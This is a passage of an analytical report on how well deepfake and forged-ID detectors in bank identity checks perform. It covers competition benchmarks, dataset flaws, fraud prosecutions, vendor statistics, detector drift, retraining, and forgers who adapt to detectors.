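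Only six teams beat TruFor, the organisers' ready-made baseline detector. The winning team, Sunlight from Sun Yat-sen University, scored 0.99 on the fictional FantasyID cards and 0.72 on the real documents. Four of the other five leading teams also did worse on real documents. The exception was UAM-Biometrics, which had the lowest FantasyID score of the six, 0.71, but the best score on real documents, 0.79.

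Many entries depended on TruFor, a ready-made detector that performed almost at random on FantasyID cards with swapped faces. Two teams had used it without retraining and added simple checks, such as whether the dates on a card made sense. Their detectors also performed almost at random on these cards. Other teams did better after training or adapting their models, so the failure was specific to ready-made detectors.

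No entry did better than chance at detecting finely blended changes to a single text field, such as a surname or birth date. A forger may need to change only the birth date. In the track that required teams to mark the altered pixels, the correlation between the marked and the truly altered areas was close to zero for every team.

### Nine public models on unfamiliar cards

Das and colleagues benchmarked nine available models on forgeries outside the models' training data. With thresholds set to accept 1% of forgeries (1% APCER), all nine rejected more than 70% of genuine documents. At their default thresholds, the models accepted between 24% and 37% of the forgeries.

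Two of the nine came from the DeepID challenge. Sunlight's winning detector had an EER of 51%, about what guessing would produce, and EdgeDoc, from the third-placed team, had 47%. The test was not a fair one for either, because both look for digital alterations, which printing can mask. But at the default threshold, Sunlight also rejected 62% of the genuine documents and EdgeDoc rejected 76%. A bank that installed either detector without adjusting it to its own customers' photographs would have turned away most genuine customers.

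General-purpose models such as GPT-5 did better on EER without any training for the task. For each document, they output a verdict and a confidence level, which served as the score. Such models probably use a few round numbers most often, so many documents can share the same score, and a slightly stricter threshold then rejects all of them at once. This may explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected only 3% of genuine documents at its default setting but 100% when the threshold was set for an APCER of 5%.

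The benchmark is small, and its images are not independent. Das and colleagues photographed each forged card with four devices, so one convincing card could account for four of the five or six forged images that a detector can accept at a 1% APCER. All the forgeries were printed cards, so the results do not cover injection. The researchers queried the general-purpose models in June 2026, and newer models have since replaced them. Das and colleagues call the benchmark a stress test, not a certification. Its results are still good reason to distrust an untested detector on unfamiliar documents.

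### Why public datasets mislead

Privacy law largely prevents researchers from sharing photographs of real identity documents, so most public datasets use mock-ups. Das and colleagues audited nine public datasets and dataset families from 2019 to 2025. Only FakeIDet-db contained material from real documents, as small anonymised patches from Spanish IDs. Most of the others contained printouts, screen displays or simple digital edits. Only FantasyID contained edits made with generative AI, and none combined physical forgeries, digital composites and fully generated documents.

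Images that datasets label as genuine can also be altered. Korshunov and colleagues point out in *FantasyID* that the makers of the widely used MIDV-500 dataset started with 50 sample documents from the web and digitally removed the word "specimen". Several later datasets reuse these images as genuine examples. A detector trained on them learns to treat some signs of editing as normal. Another dataset, of Korean cards, puts artificial faces on its genuine examples, which could teach a detector to ignore generated portraits.

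A dataset can also contain clues unrelated to forgery. Before training its DeepID entry, the Sunlight team noticed that the genuine images had a JPEG compression quality of 95 and the forged ones 75. A detector could score well on these images just by measuring compression, but it would then fail when a forger saved the file at a higher quality. The team varied the compression randomly during training to prevent this.

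Commercial results on public datasets may also be inflated. Howard and colleagues note that developers can add these datasets to their training data, and that a system does better on images it has already seen. DHS and the competition organisers therefore keep their test images private. This makes their results more trustworthy, but outsiders can't inspect the images for hidden clues or check how well they represent current forgeries.

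Relatively few real documents can close some of the gap between datasets and deployment. In one study that Das and colleagues cite, images from 50 people were enough to adapt a detector to a new country's cards. Across four Latin American countries, the adapted detector had an average EER of 3.1% and rejected 2.8% of genuine documents at 5% APCER. The study included only screen and colour-print attacks, so it does not show whether the method works for injected forgeries. Microblink's *The FREUID Challenge 2026* announced a competition with a wider range of attacks and documents, including AI-generated edits and types of document that existing datasets rarely cover.

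Perfect scores in company announcements need careful reading. Microblink says it achieved "100 percent deepfake detection in DHS-powered testing". This probably refers to IDNet, a DHS-supported public dataset of more than 800,000 images. Microblink's *Detect Identity Fraud With The Deepfake Data Trove* (2025) promotes IDNet as a way to test identity checks. The claim cannot refer to the RIVR document test, in which Microblink's system accepted 0.88% of fakes. IDNet's genuine examples are synthetic too, and none of its images went through a camera, so a perfect score there would show that a system can separate one kind of synthetic image from another.

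The claim also doesn't include a false rejection rate. Microblink's RIVR result sounds less impressive but is much better evidence, because it covers real IDs and includes both error rates.

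## What do court cases and fraud figures show about forgeries that got through?

Independent tests use forgeries that the tester prepared. Evidence about the forgeries criminals submit comes mainly from prosecutions, which describe a few cases in detail, and from counts published by companies that sell identity checks. Neither source directly shows what share of forgeries gets through.

### OnlyFake

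From about 2021 to 2024, a Ukrainian named Yurii Nazarenko ran OnlyFake, a website that sold images of fake passports, driving licences and other documents. In February 2026 he pleaded guilty in a New York federal court to conspiracy to commit fraud in connection with identification documents. *Creator Of “OnlyFake” Charged And Pleads Guilty* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, 2026) reports that customers generated at least about 10,000 fake IDs on the site and that Nazarenko agreed to forfeit $1.2 million in proceeds.

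The true number of IDs may be much higher. Frank on Fraud's *OnlyFake Boss Arrested For Creating 10,000 Fake Digital IDs* reports that Nazarenko initially charged $15 per document, and at that price $1.2 million would be 80,000 documents. This estimate is rough because he may have raised his prices and the cryptocurrency he received may have gained value.

The plea establishes that Nazarenko sold forgeries, but not how many fooled a bank. Prosecutors say the images allowed buyers to get around KYC checks, but they don't say how many accounts the buyers opened, and their announcement doesn't mention AI. According to Frank on Fraud, Nazarenko himself claimed that OnlyFake used neural networks, which helped draw the attention of the news site 404 Media in 2024. He had a commercial reason to make the claim, and the two forgery services that Vinogradov examined probably relied mainly on templates.

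The announcement does not explain how the investigation began or credit any bank's detector. Press coverage had already made OnlyFake notorious by then.

### The ABN AMRO accounts

In 2025 a 34-year-old man opened 47 accounts at the Dutch bank ABN AMRO in other people's names. The Amsterdam district court sentenced him in June 2026 to 30 months in prison, six of them suspended, as the news aggregator Drimble reported in *2,5 jaar cel voor man die foto´s vervalste om bankrekeningen te openen* (2026). Coverage of the trial in March, including Dutch News' *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (2026), put the number of accounts at 46.

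The man submitted other people's identity documents with doctored images of his own face. Amsterdams Dagblad's *2,5 jaar cel voor oplichten bank met deepfake-technologie* (2026) reports that the bank's verification system accepted the manipulated photos. Public accounts don't establish whether he injected the selfies or uploaded them, so it is unclear which defence would have stopped him.

Dutch News reports that the fraud came to light when one application combined a woman's ID with a selfie showing a man's face. The bank then investigated and found the other accounts. Brightside's *Deepfake Bank Fraud*, a blog post from a company that sells security training, says a human reviewer noticed the mismatch after the automated system missed it. Dutch News does not say who or what noticed it. In both reports, the clue was a mismatch anyone could have seen, not a statistical trace of a generator.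 Without that poor forgery, the dozens of better ones might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

The man denied knowing about the deepfakes. He told the court he had photographed himself for a job making AI-generated videos, and that someone else had created the images by controlling his computer remotely. Prosecutors pointed out that several of the photographs and documents were on his phone and that he had transferred money to some of the accounts. According to iProov (2026), a company that sells face verification, border police had also found debit cards and PINs for several of the accounts in his car, along with dozens of fake IDs. The court ordered further investigation in March and convicted him in June. Most of the reported evidence against him was of a kind that existed before deepfakes.

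The court also ordered him to pay the bank just over €13,000, according to Drimble's *Celstraf voor oplichten van ABN Amro met behulp van deepfakes* (2026). That is less than €300 per account. Brightside says investigators linked the accounts to bank-helpdesk fraud, in which callers pose as bank staff and persuade people to move money. Other people bear much of the loss in this kind of fraud, so a bank that looked only at its own losses could easily overlook the forged accounts.

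### A case that includes the failed attempts

Brightside also describes a Hong Kong case in which police arrested eight people in April 2025. The group had allegedly used 21 stolen identity cards to make 44 bank account applications, and about 30 succeeded. This is a rare case in which the number of attempts is reported, and it implies a success rate of roughly two thirds.

That rate is not an estimate of how often forgers succeed in general. Police are more likely to find a group that has opened many accounts than one whose applications all failed, which would make the rate too high. But court cases also leave out groups whose forgeries nobody noticed, and those groups may have succeeded more often.

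### Official warnings

In November 2024 the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) issued an alert about deepfakes aimed at financial institutions. Since 2023 it had received more reports of suspected deepfakes from institutions, often involving altered or generated identity documents. FinCEN noted that institutions often discovered these documents when they re-examined paperwork for accounts they had already opened, which is direct evidence that forgeries had passed the first check. But institutions can only report forgeries they suspect, so the alert could not show how many remained undiscovered.

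An absence of known cases is no more informative. In May 2024 the Dutch finance minister answered a member of parliament's questions about a news story on criminals who copied people's faces to empty their bank accounts. He said that particular incident had not happened in Europe or at a Dutch bank (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid De Vree (PVV) aan de Minister van Financiën*, 2024). The man in Amsterdam opened his 47 accounts the following year.

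A later warning from the European Banking Authority (2026) is for consumers and doesn't cover banks' identity checks. The Authority advises people to look for poor grammar, unnatural speech, and lips or shadows that don't match the rest of a video, but it acknowledges that AI helps fraudsters hide errors and can produce natural-sounding speech. The advice may help consumers spot a careless fake, but they have little reason to feel reassured if they see none of these signs.

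### What a count of detected deepfakes measures

Companies that sell identity checks see far more attempts than any court does, and many publish annual figures. They also profit when customers consider the threat serious. Even if a company counts honestly, its figure includes only what its detectors flagged. If *N* is the number of checks and *p* the share of them that involve a forgery, then

detections = *N* × (*p* × recall + (1 − *p*) × BPCER).

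Detections can rise because the company runs more checks or broadens its definition of "deepfake", because forgers attack more often, or because the detector catches a larger share of forgeries or wrongly flags more genuine customers. Unless someone confirms the flagged cases, the count includes these false alarms, which may outnumber the forgeries.

Entrust, which sells identity checks, published its *2027 Identity Fraud Report* in November 2026. In the company's data for the year to August 2026, deepfake detections rose 165%, to an average of one every three minutes, or about 175,000 a year.

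Two other figures from Entrust suggest that most of this rise came from running more checks. The number of injection attacks it detected grew 224% from the previous year, but the rate grew only 40%, which implies about 2.3 times as many checks (3.24 / 1.4). If the number of checks for deepfakes grew by the same factor, deepfake detections per check rose only about 15%. An improvement in recall from 70% to 80% would be enough to explain that, with no change in the share of applicants using deepfakes.

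This calculation assumes that Entrust used the same checks for both kinds of attack, and it can't account for changes in the mix of customers. Financial services accounted for 93.5% of the deepfakes detected, and attacks on digital-first banks rose more than eightfold, so a few new clients of this kind could change the total considerably. The 165% figure may reflect a real increase in attacks, but it isn't enough to establish one.

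Different companies' figures are also hard to reconcile. Shufti's *Identity Fraud Report 2026* (2026) puts fraud at 22.49% of identity checks for cryptocurrency firms in the first half of 2026. Entrust's figure for the crypto industry is 5.8%. The two companies have different clients and may define fraud differently, but with a roughly fourfold gap, neither figure can serve as a general rate. The industry is still working on shared definitions. Singal (2026), in *Beyond ‘deepfake’*, reports that researchers at the identity company Persona and the University at Buffalo launched a taxonomy in September to give companies common terms for selfie fraud.

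The share of detected document fraud that Entrust grades as "medium", its grade for more convincing fakes, rose from about 2% to 39% in one year. Detected document fraud fell overall from 3.1% to 2.5% of checks, so medium-grade fakes rose from about 6 to about 98 per 10,000 checks. Entrust concludes that fraudsters have become more professional. They may have, but a sixteenfold rise in a year could also reflect a change in how Entrust grades fakes, or a detector that now catches fakes it used to miss.

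### A fall in detections is ambiguous too

Entrust calls the lower rate of document fraud evidence of progress. Combining that rate with Entrust's breakdown by type gives approximate numbers of detected fakes per 10,000 checks:

| Type of document fraud | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical counterfeits | 140 | 150 |
| Physical forgeries | 20 | 10 |
| Digital counterfeits | 30 | 20 |
| Digital forgeries | 260 | 70 |
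| All types | 450 | 250 |

Physical counterfeits rose from 32.3% to 61.1% of document fraud over these two years, mainly because detected digital forgeries fell by more than 70%. The number of physical counterfeits relative to checks hardly changed, although Entrust presents the increase in share as growth driven by profitable, high-quality fakes.

Forgers may have abandoned digital editing because detectors had become good at catching it, or their edits may have improved with help from generators, so that more of them now pass. Detection counts would look the same in either case. The second explanation is plausible enough to matter because finely blended text edits defeated every entry in the DeepID challenge.

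Entrust's conclusions also tend to favour its products, whether the numbers rise or fall. It treats the rise in deepfake detections as evidence of a growing threat, and an 81% fall in fraud rates at traditional banks since 2024 as a sign of what investment in identity checks can achieve. Both conclusions may be correct, but the detection counts alone don't support either.

A count of deepfakes would miss fraud that uses genuine media, and so would a perfect deepfake detector. Entrust says a significant share of injected media consists of stolen but genuine photos, videos or documents.

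### How to measure the missed share

To estimate how many forgeries get through, a bank needs information about the applications its detector approved. The most direct method is to submit test forgeries to the live system and count how many pass. Because the bank knows how many it submitted, it can calculate APCER (the share of forgeries wrongly accepted) under real conditions, including customers' phones, compression and human review. If the true rate is around 5%, about 460 independent forgeries would measure it to within two percentage points. The bank would need a separate sample for each type of attack, and it would learn little about methods its testers hadn't thought of.

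When fraud comes to light later, the bank can trace each fraudulent account back to its application and check whether the document or face was forged, as ABN AMRO did after finding the mismatched selfie. This catches methods that testers would not have invented, but it takes time and gives only a minimum count of forgeries, because some accounts never cause a loss that anyone connects to one. This is especially true if the customer is an invented person, since there is no victim to complain.

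A second detection method can help estimate how many forgeries got through. Suppose one method finds 100 forgeries, another finds 80, and 40 are the same. The second method found 40% of the forgeries that the first one found, so if the two work independently, it probably found about 40% of all forgeries. That puts the total at about 200, of which both methods missed about 60. In practice, two detectors often miss the same convincing forgeries, which makes the estimate too low. A method that uses different evidence, such as the clustering that found 222 missed frauds among Canadian documents, is therefore more useful than a second detector of the same type.

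Random audits avoid that problem if the auditors use stronger evidence than the original check did, such as by reading the document's chip, asking the issuing authority for the portrait it holds, or meeting the customer in person. But these audits are expensive because so few accepted customers are forgers. In the earlier example of 100,000 applicants, the figure was about one in 1,900, so a bank would have to audit some 38,000 customers to find 20 forgers. It could audit fewer by checking riskier accounts more often and weighting the results to correct for this, as long as it still audited some accounts that looked entirely safe.

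## How quickly does a detector fail on newer generators?

An audit can show how many forgeries a bank's detector missed last quarter, but not how long that figure will hold, because generators keep changing and the forgeries change with them. Drift is a change in a detector's inputs that isn't meant to evade that detector, such as when a popular face-swapping app moves to a better model. Forgers who adjust to a detector's decisions can do more damage, but drift alone has reduced detectors' performance by anything from a few points of AUROC to nearly half their recall, depending on how researchers tested them. These tests used faces and ordinary pictures, so their results apply only indirectly to forged documents.

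### Eight months between training and testing

*Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection* (Richings, Leblanc and colleagues, 2025), from the UK's Alan Turing Institute, provides the most direct measurement of how quickly detectors fail on newer generators. The study used two versions of DeepSpeak, a dataset of real and faked videos of people talking to a webcam, which are similar to the video selfies used in identity checks. The versions, from August 2024 and April 2025, show different people and contain fakes made with different software.

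The detector uses one network to score single frames of the face and a second to examine how the frames change over time. Richings and colleagues trained a detector on each version and tested both detectors on both versions.

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC | Fakes caught (recall) | Real videos wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 version | 2024 version | 99.7% | 98.7% | 2.7% |
| 2024 version | 2025 version | 90.2% | 64.2% | 4.2% |
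| 2025 version | 2025 version | 99.8% | 99.2% | 0.3% |
| 2025 version | 2024 version | 94.5% | 97.8% | 24.2% |

The detector trained on the 2024 version missed 1.3% of the fakes in that version and 35.8% of those in the 2025 version. At those rates, if 1,000 forgers had applied to a bank that used the detector, it would have missed 13 of them with the 2024 fakes and 358 with the 2025 fakes.

AUROC fell much less than recall because it measures only how well the detector ranks fakes above real videos. Most of the newer fakes still scored higher than most real videos, but many fell below the threshold. A bank would need labelled examples of the new fakes to reset the threshold well.

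The two versions differ in the types of fakes they contain as well as in age. The fakes in the 2024 version are all face swaps or lip-syncs, in which software redraws the mouth to match new audio. About half of those in the 2025 version are avatars, which are videos generated from a single photograph. The older detector's overall recall on the 2025 version is consistent with missing 36% of every type, but also with missing about 70% of the avatars and none of the other fakes.

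Richings and colleagues found what they call weak evidence that novelty mattered. In a plot of the features that the older detector extracted from each video, avatars lay between real videos and face swaps, as if the detector had no category for them.

A dataset can also be newer than the software used to make its fakes. Some face swaps in the 2025 version come from SimSwap, published in 2020, and some lip-syncs in the 2024 version come from a tool published in 2022.

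The last row of the table is another reason not to attribute the whole loss to better generators. The detector trained on the 2025 version lost about five points of AUROC when tested on the older videos, mainly because it rejected nearly a quarter of the real ones. Progress in forgery can't explain a loss on older videos. Differences in people, cameras or video processing could, and they may also account for part of the loss on newer videos.

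Still, the newer version does seem harder in itself. In *Deepfake Detection that Generalizes Across Benchmarks*, Yermakov, Cech and colleagues (2025) tested three detectors they had trained without either version. AUROC was 87–90% on the 2024 videos and 78–79% on the 2025 videos.

### How much new data restores accuracy?

A detector of the same design caught 99.2% of the newer fakes after training on the newer version, so those fakes did contain traces it could learn. To find out how many examples this takes, Richings and colleagues trained the frame-scoring network on 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the people in the 2025 training set. They did this starting from the detector they had already trained on the 2024 version, and again starting from a network trained only to recognise objects in everyday photographs.

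The old detector was the better starting point with data from a few dozen people, but the general-purpose network did better with data from about 100 or more and reached a higher final accuracy. Each person appears in dozens of videos, so 100 people means several thousand clips.

Starting from the old detector particularly hurt performance on avatars. With half the new training data, the network that started from it had an F1 score of 61.7% on avatars, compared with 81.2% for the network first trained on everyday photographs. Richings and colleagues suggest that the old detector had specialised in traces that many newer fakes lack. Their set-up may also have widened the gap, because they let less of the old detector change during retraining and trained it at a slower rate.

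A bank with access to the new generator can produce these examples itself. Otherwise it has to collect them from attacks, and a detector in this state would miss more than a third of them.

### Pictures that circulated between 2023 and 2025

Researchers built DeepSpeak to test detectors. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) instead uses images that people had posted on the social network X and other users had flagged as misleading. Its dataset contains 10,866 AI-generated images from 2023 to 2025 and an equal number of real photographs with false captions, matched by year. The paper tests three specialised detectors and three general-purpose AI models on these images without retraining. The table shows the four models for which it reports recall at both ends of the period.

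| Model | Type | Recall, early 2023 | Recall, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RINE | Specialised detector | 74.7% | 39.3% |
| B-Free | Specialised detector | 70.7% | 41.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | General-purpose | 82.2% | 62.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | General-purpose | 61.1% | 45.7% |

RINE's false alarm rate hardly changed over the same period. It wrongly flagged about 31% of real photographs overall, and by late 2025 it caught 39% of the fakes, which is little better than flagging pictures at random. Its accuracy on the test set, which was half real and half fake, fell from 74% to 54%.

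A bank could easily mistake such a decline for a fall in fraud, because complaints from honest customers would not rise.

Chrysidis and colleagues labelled the images by applying keywords and an AI model to the notes that users had written. When they checked a sample by hand, they agreed with 91% of the "AI-generated" labels. A 9% error rate is too small to explain a 35-point fall unless the errors were concentrated in the later years.

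Selection is a more serious problem. An image entered the dataset only if a user had questioned it, so the most convincing fakes are probably missing and true recall may be even lower. Chrysidis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the early images may have been in the general-purpose models' training data, which would inflate the early scores and exaggerate the decline. The subjects and styles of AI pictures also changed over these years, so the figures don't isolate the effect of better generators.

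### Date-ordered tests

Researchers usually train a detector on part of a dataset and test it on the rest, split at random. Both parts contain output from the same generators, so the results give little indication of how well the detector will work on next year's generators. A stricter test withholds one generator from training, but the detector may still train on generators released after it. A date-ordered test avoids this by training the detector on generators released up to a cutoff date and testing it on later ones. Researchers then move the cutoff forward and repeat. These are the conditions a bank faces, since it can't train a detector on generators that don't exist yet.

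Two studies of this kind reached very different results. *Revisiting Deepfake Detection* (Fontana, Diko and colleagues, 2025) simulated several years of monthly detector updates, using six datasets released between 2018 and 2024. It tested 618 combinations of training method and settings. In the main results, average AUROC on datasets that had not yet appeared in the simulation was between 0.47 and 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. The best result any combination achieved on the next dataset was 0.594. On average, the detectors' advantage over chance fell by about half with each further dataset.

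The experiments by Fontana and colleagues don't support their broad conclusion that every generator leaves a unique signature that does not carry over to others, and that no detector trained only once can generalise. They used very small models that can run on a phone, and the monthly updates used at most 64,000 images in total. More importantly, the six datasets have so little in common that each step forward in time also changes the kind of material. The first four consist mainly of faces, many of them from face-swap videos, while the last two contain general pictures made with the image generator Stable Diffusion.

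Differences in how people selected and processed the images probably caused much of the failure. The last two datasets both include images from the same version of Stable Diffusion. If only the generator's signature mattered, a detector that had learned one dataset should have done well on the other, but its score was at most 0.594, as it was at every other step.

Pellegrini, Pandolfini and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors*, used more uniform material. Their benchmark contains 36 image generators from 2017 to 2024, sorted by date into groups of four. They trained a detector on each group and all earlier ones, then tested it on those generators and on the next four. All test images went through the same simulated uploading and compression. Across four types of network, average AUROC was 5 to 7 points lower on the next group than on the generators used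 in training. The strongest network scored 99.3% on past generators and 94.6% on future ones.

Better training closed much of that gap. Pellegrini and colleagues compressed the training images up to three times, as happens when people repeatedly share a picture, and trained for four passes over the data instead of one. These changes raised the strongest network's AUROC on the next group to 97.4%. For one of the smaller networks, the more realistic image processing alone raised AUROC from 85.1% to 92.8%. Some of the apparent failure to anticipate new generators is therefore sensitivity to compression, which developers can correct through training.

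This is the most encouraging result on drift, but each group covers less than a year on average, so the test covers only a short period ahead. The benchmark also focuses on wholly synthetic images rather than partly edited ones. Pellegrini and colleagues report AUROC, not error rates at a strict threshold.

### Is the problem age or unfamiliarity?

A detector might fail on newer generators because they are better, or because they are unlike anything in its training data. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (Biswas, 2026) reports "no independent temporal effect" on calibration across 21 generators from 2016 to 2024. Calibration is whether a detector's scores can be read as probabilities, so that 90% of the items it scores at 0.9 are fake. The result does not rule out an effect of age on how often detectors misclassify items.

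Biswas had expected calibration to get worse as generators evolved. For the main detector, calibration error did rise slightly with release year (correlation 0.30), but the correlation fell to 0.01 once Biswas held AUROC constant. So among generators that the detector recognised equally well, its scores were no more misleading for newer ones. A bank needs to know whether the detector recognises newer generators less well, and this comparison can't show that because it holds AUROC constant. Newer generators did have somewhat lower AUROC (correlation −0.30), but with only 21 generators this could easily be chance.

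The individual results are more informative than the correlation. The detector had trained only on face swaps, and grouping Biswas's figures by type of forgery gives the following averages:

| Type of forgery | Generators | Release years | Average AUROC | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face swaps | 6 | 2016–2023 | 0.91 | 0.82–0.95 |
| Real faces animated by software | 6 | 2019–2023 | 0.64 | 0.43–0.82 |
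| Wholly synthetic faces | 9 | 2020–2024 | 0.63 | 0.43–0.77 |

The type of forgery made far more difference than the generator's year. The detector's AUROC was 0.47 on a lip-sync tool from 2019, slightly worse than chance, but above 0.93 on two face-swap generators from 2023. An old generator can evidently defeat a detector that was never trained on its kind of fake. The good results on recent face swaps don't show that the detector would detect a face swap it had never seen, because Biswas counts all six face-swap generators as part of what it was trained for.

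Yermakov and colleagues provide stronger evidence that detectors do not simply get worse as datasets get newer. They trained detectors on a 2019 dataset containing four forgery methods, and tested them on 14 datasets released between 2019 and 2025. They adjusted only 0.03% of the parameters of large pretrained image networks, so that the networks would keep their general knowledge of images instead of memorising the four methods. The best version averaged 91.6% AUROC, but scored 98.2% on one dataset from 2024 and only 85.6% on one from 2019.

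However, its two lowest scores, 83.5% and 79.4%, were on the two datasets from 2025. Yermakov and colleagues also used clips from 2024 and 2025 datasets to monitor training and choose settings, and the pretrained networks are newer than 2019. A developer in 2019 could not have built these detectors, so their results probably understate how far the scores of a real 2019 detector would have fallen.

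A company's test of its own product also points to unfamiliarity as a cause of failure. BitMind sells a detector that it updates frequently, and *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (Miyachi and Uys, 2026) tested one version on images from 21 generators. AUROC was at least 0.999 for 18 of them but only 0.856 for Hourglass. Hourglass produces pixels directly, so its images lack the trace that many generators leave when they enlarge a compact representation. Miyachi and Uys think this may explain the failure, though they note that the detector had no trouble with some other generators whose images also lack the trace.

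A generator's unfamiliarity to the detector explains these results better than its age does. Age matters mainly because newer generators are more likely to use techniques the detector was not trained on, although the DeepSpeak results suggest that some are also inherently harder to detect. The time a detector takes to fail therefore varies. Recall fell by about 35 points both in the DeepSpeak test and for RINE on pictures from X, but over eight months in the first case and about two and a half years in the second. A bank could see little change for a year and then lose much of its protection when forgers adopt a technique, new or old, that was missing from its detector's training.

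### Does variety in the training data slow the loss?

If unfamiliarity is the main cause, training on more kinds of generator should help, and there is some direct evidence that it does. Miyachi and Uys cite results from Community Forensics, a dataset of images from thousands of publicly shared generators. A detector trained on it reached 89.2% accuracy on the dataset's own test, compared with 81.8% for one trained on GenImage, which covers eight generators.

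Yermakov and colleagues also argue for varied training data. A detector they trained only on the 2025 version of DeepSpeak did well on that version and poorly on several older datasets, while the one trained on the 2019 dataset did well across a wider range. They attribute this to the variety of the older data, but by their count the 2019 dataset has four generators and the 2025 version of DeepSpeak has six, so the number of generators can't be the reason. The older dataset may resemble more of the test sets, many of which consist of face swaps.

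In another experiment, Yermakov and colleagues trained some detectors on fakes and the real videos they were made from, and others on fakes and unrelated real videos. The numbers of real and fake videos were the same. Detectors trained on matching pairs did better on unfamiliar datasets, probably because both videos in a pair showed the same person and background, so only traces of forgery could distinguish them. Without such pairs, even a large collection may teach a detector differences that have nothing to do with forgery.

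Pellegrini and colleagues' results suggest that training on old generators helps a detector recognise future ones. Their strongest network had an AUROC of 91.7% on the next group of generators when each update used only the newest four, and 94.6% when each update used all generators to date. The second approach also involved much more training, so the variety of generators may account for only part of the difference.

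### What regular retraining recovers

Retraining on everything takes more computation as the collection grows, but training only on new forgeries makes a network lose some of what it had learned, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. This is a security problem because forgers can keep using old generators. In Pellegrini and colleagues' tests, one of the smaller networks scored 92.0% AUROC on past generators when retrained on everything, and 82.1% when retrained on only the newest group.

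A common remedy is replay, which mixes a sample of old forgeries into each update. Pellegrini and colleagues kept all the images from the newest generators, half of those from the previous group, a third from the one before, and so on. With replay, the smaller network scored 89.6% on past generators. Averaged over the four networks, AUROC on the next group was 0.9 points lower than with full retraining, and replay used 43% as much computation. They calculate that after 20 years of updates, replay would use about 12% as much computation as full retraining, because old generators would make up less and less of the data.

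Fontana and colleagues also found that small updates can preserve what a detector has already learned. Their best combination, which used replay, ended with an AUROC of 0.932 across all six datasets, compared with 0.777 for the same model without protection against forgetting and 0.960 for full retraining. The updates needed about 155 times less computing time than full retraining. They did not help with datasets that had not yet appeared, on which the same combination averaged 0.528.

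BitMind's tests show how much an updated detector gains over one left unchanged. Miyachi and Uys ran three dated versions of their detectors on images and videos from recent generators, none of which the November 2025 versions had trained on.

| Version | AUROC, images | AUROC, video |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 0.842 | 0.864 |
| January 2026 | 0.891 | 0.904 |
| April 2026 | 0.902 | 0.936 |

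The later versions had already been trained on other output from the same generators and may also have had different designs. The comparison therefore measures how well BitMind updates its detectors for known generators, not whether those detectors can recognize output from new ones.

Miyachi and Uys froze the April versions of BitMind's image and video detectors and ran them on fakes produced more than two months later. At the default threshold, the image detector caught 92.3% and the video detector 80.0%. But the fakes came from the same competition that supplies BitMind's training data, so they may have resembled fakes the detectors had trained on. The sample also contained no genuine media, so the test could not measure false alarms. On a separate set of videos that had circulated in 2024, the video detector caught 24% of the fakes when it was allowed to flag only 1% of real clips.

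## What changes when the forger can learn from the detector?

Drift can reduce a detector's accuracy even if no forger knows the detector exists, but it can also improve it. An adaptive forger changes method in response to the detector's decisions and keeps only the changes that help forgeries pass, so adaptation consistently works against the detector. How quickly the forger adapts depends heavily on what the bank reveals and what an account is worth.

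Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) drew this distinction for spam filters in *Adversarial Classification*, noting that methods for handling drift let the data change over time, but not in response to the filter. To roughly imitate drift, they trained a filter on one collection of emails and tested it on another, where it did only slightly worse. When simulated spammers responded to the filter by adding harmless words to their messages, it missed every spam message in the test. The filter was simple and the result is old, but it shows that doing well under drift is no evidence that a detector will do well against people who adapt to it.

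### What a forger may know

The damage depends on how much forgers can find out. From least to most, they may know:

- Nothing about the detector. They make the best forgery they can and submit it.
- Its decisions. Almost every identity check reveals these, because the bank has to tell applicants whether it has accepted them.
- Its scores. A score shows whether a change helped even if the forgery still failed, so each attempt is much more informative.
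- The detector itself. With a copy, forgers can test changes in private as often as they like.

A forger without a copy of the detector can use another detector as a stand-in, because images altered to fool one detector often fool others. Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, measured this with five published detectors. Their strongest attack succeeded on 99.6% of images when designed against the detector under test, and on 89.8% when designed against a different one. On images from another dataset, the attack designed against a different detector succeeded 66.7% of the time.

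Serrano and colleagues conclude that attackers don't need access to the defender's data. Their experiment can't fully support this, because the researchers trained all five detectors on the same dataset and changed only the test images. A forger whose stand-in detector was trained on different data might do worse.

Banks can keep their detectors secret, but *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) calls secrecy "not a robust solution", since a classifier's details may leak and outsiders can often infer them from its decisions. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek) gives efficient ways to infer these details for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features. Modern detectors are far more complex, so the result doesn't carry over directly.

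### Repeated attempts

The simplest way to exploit a detector is to keep trying. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of passing, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts passes is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a 2% chance per attempt, a forger who makes 50 attempts has about a 64% chance of passing at least once (1 − 0.98^50).

A limit of three attempts cuts this to 6%, but only if the bank counts all of a forger's attempts together. A forger with 17 email addresses and three attempts on each has 51 attempts. The bank therefore has to link attempts from the same source, for example by recognising a device or portrait that appears under several names.

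Linking attempts to their source helps a great deal, even when it is imperfect. Suppose each attempt has a chance *p* of succeeding, and after each failure the bank has a chance *q* of recognising the source and blocking it. The forger's overall chance of success is then at most *p* ÷ (*p* + *q* − *pq*), however many attempts they plan.

| Defence | Chance that at least one forgery passes |
|---|---|
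| None, 50 attempts | 64% |
| Three attempts per email address, 17 addresses | 64% |
| Three attempts per source, all attempts linked | 6% |
| No limit, source blocked after 1 in 10 failures | 17% |
| No limit, source blocked after 1 in 5 failures | 9% |
| No limit, source blocked after 1 in 2 failures | 4% |

Linking can also expose forgeries that have already passed, as when ABN AMRO found dozens of other accounts after one mismatched selfie. But it can count against honest customers who share a device or need several tries. If a check rejected 10% of honest customers at random each time, one in 1,000 would fail three times in a row. The real number would be higher, because dim light or a poor camera can spoil every attempt.

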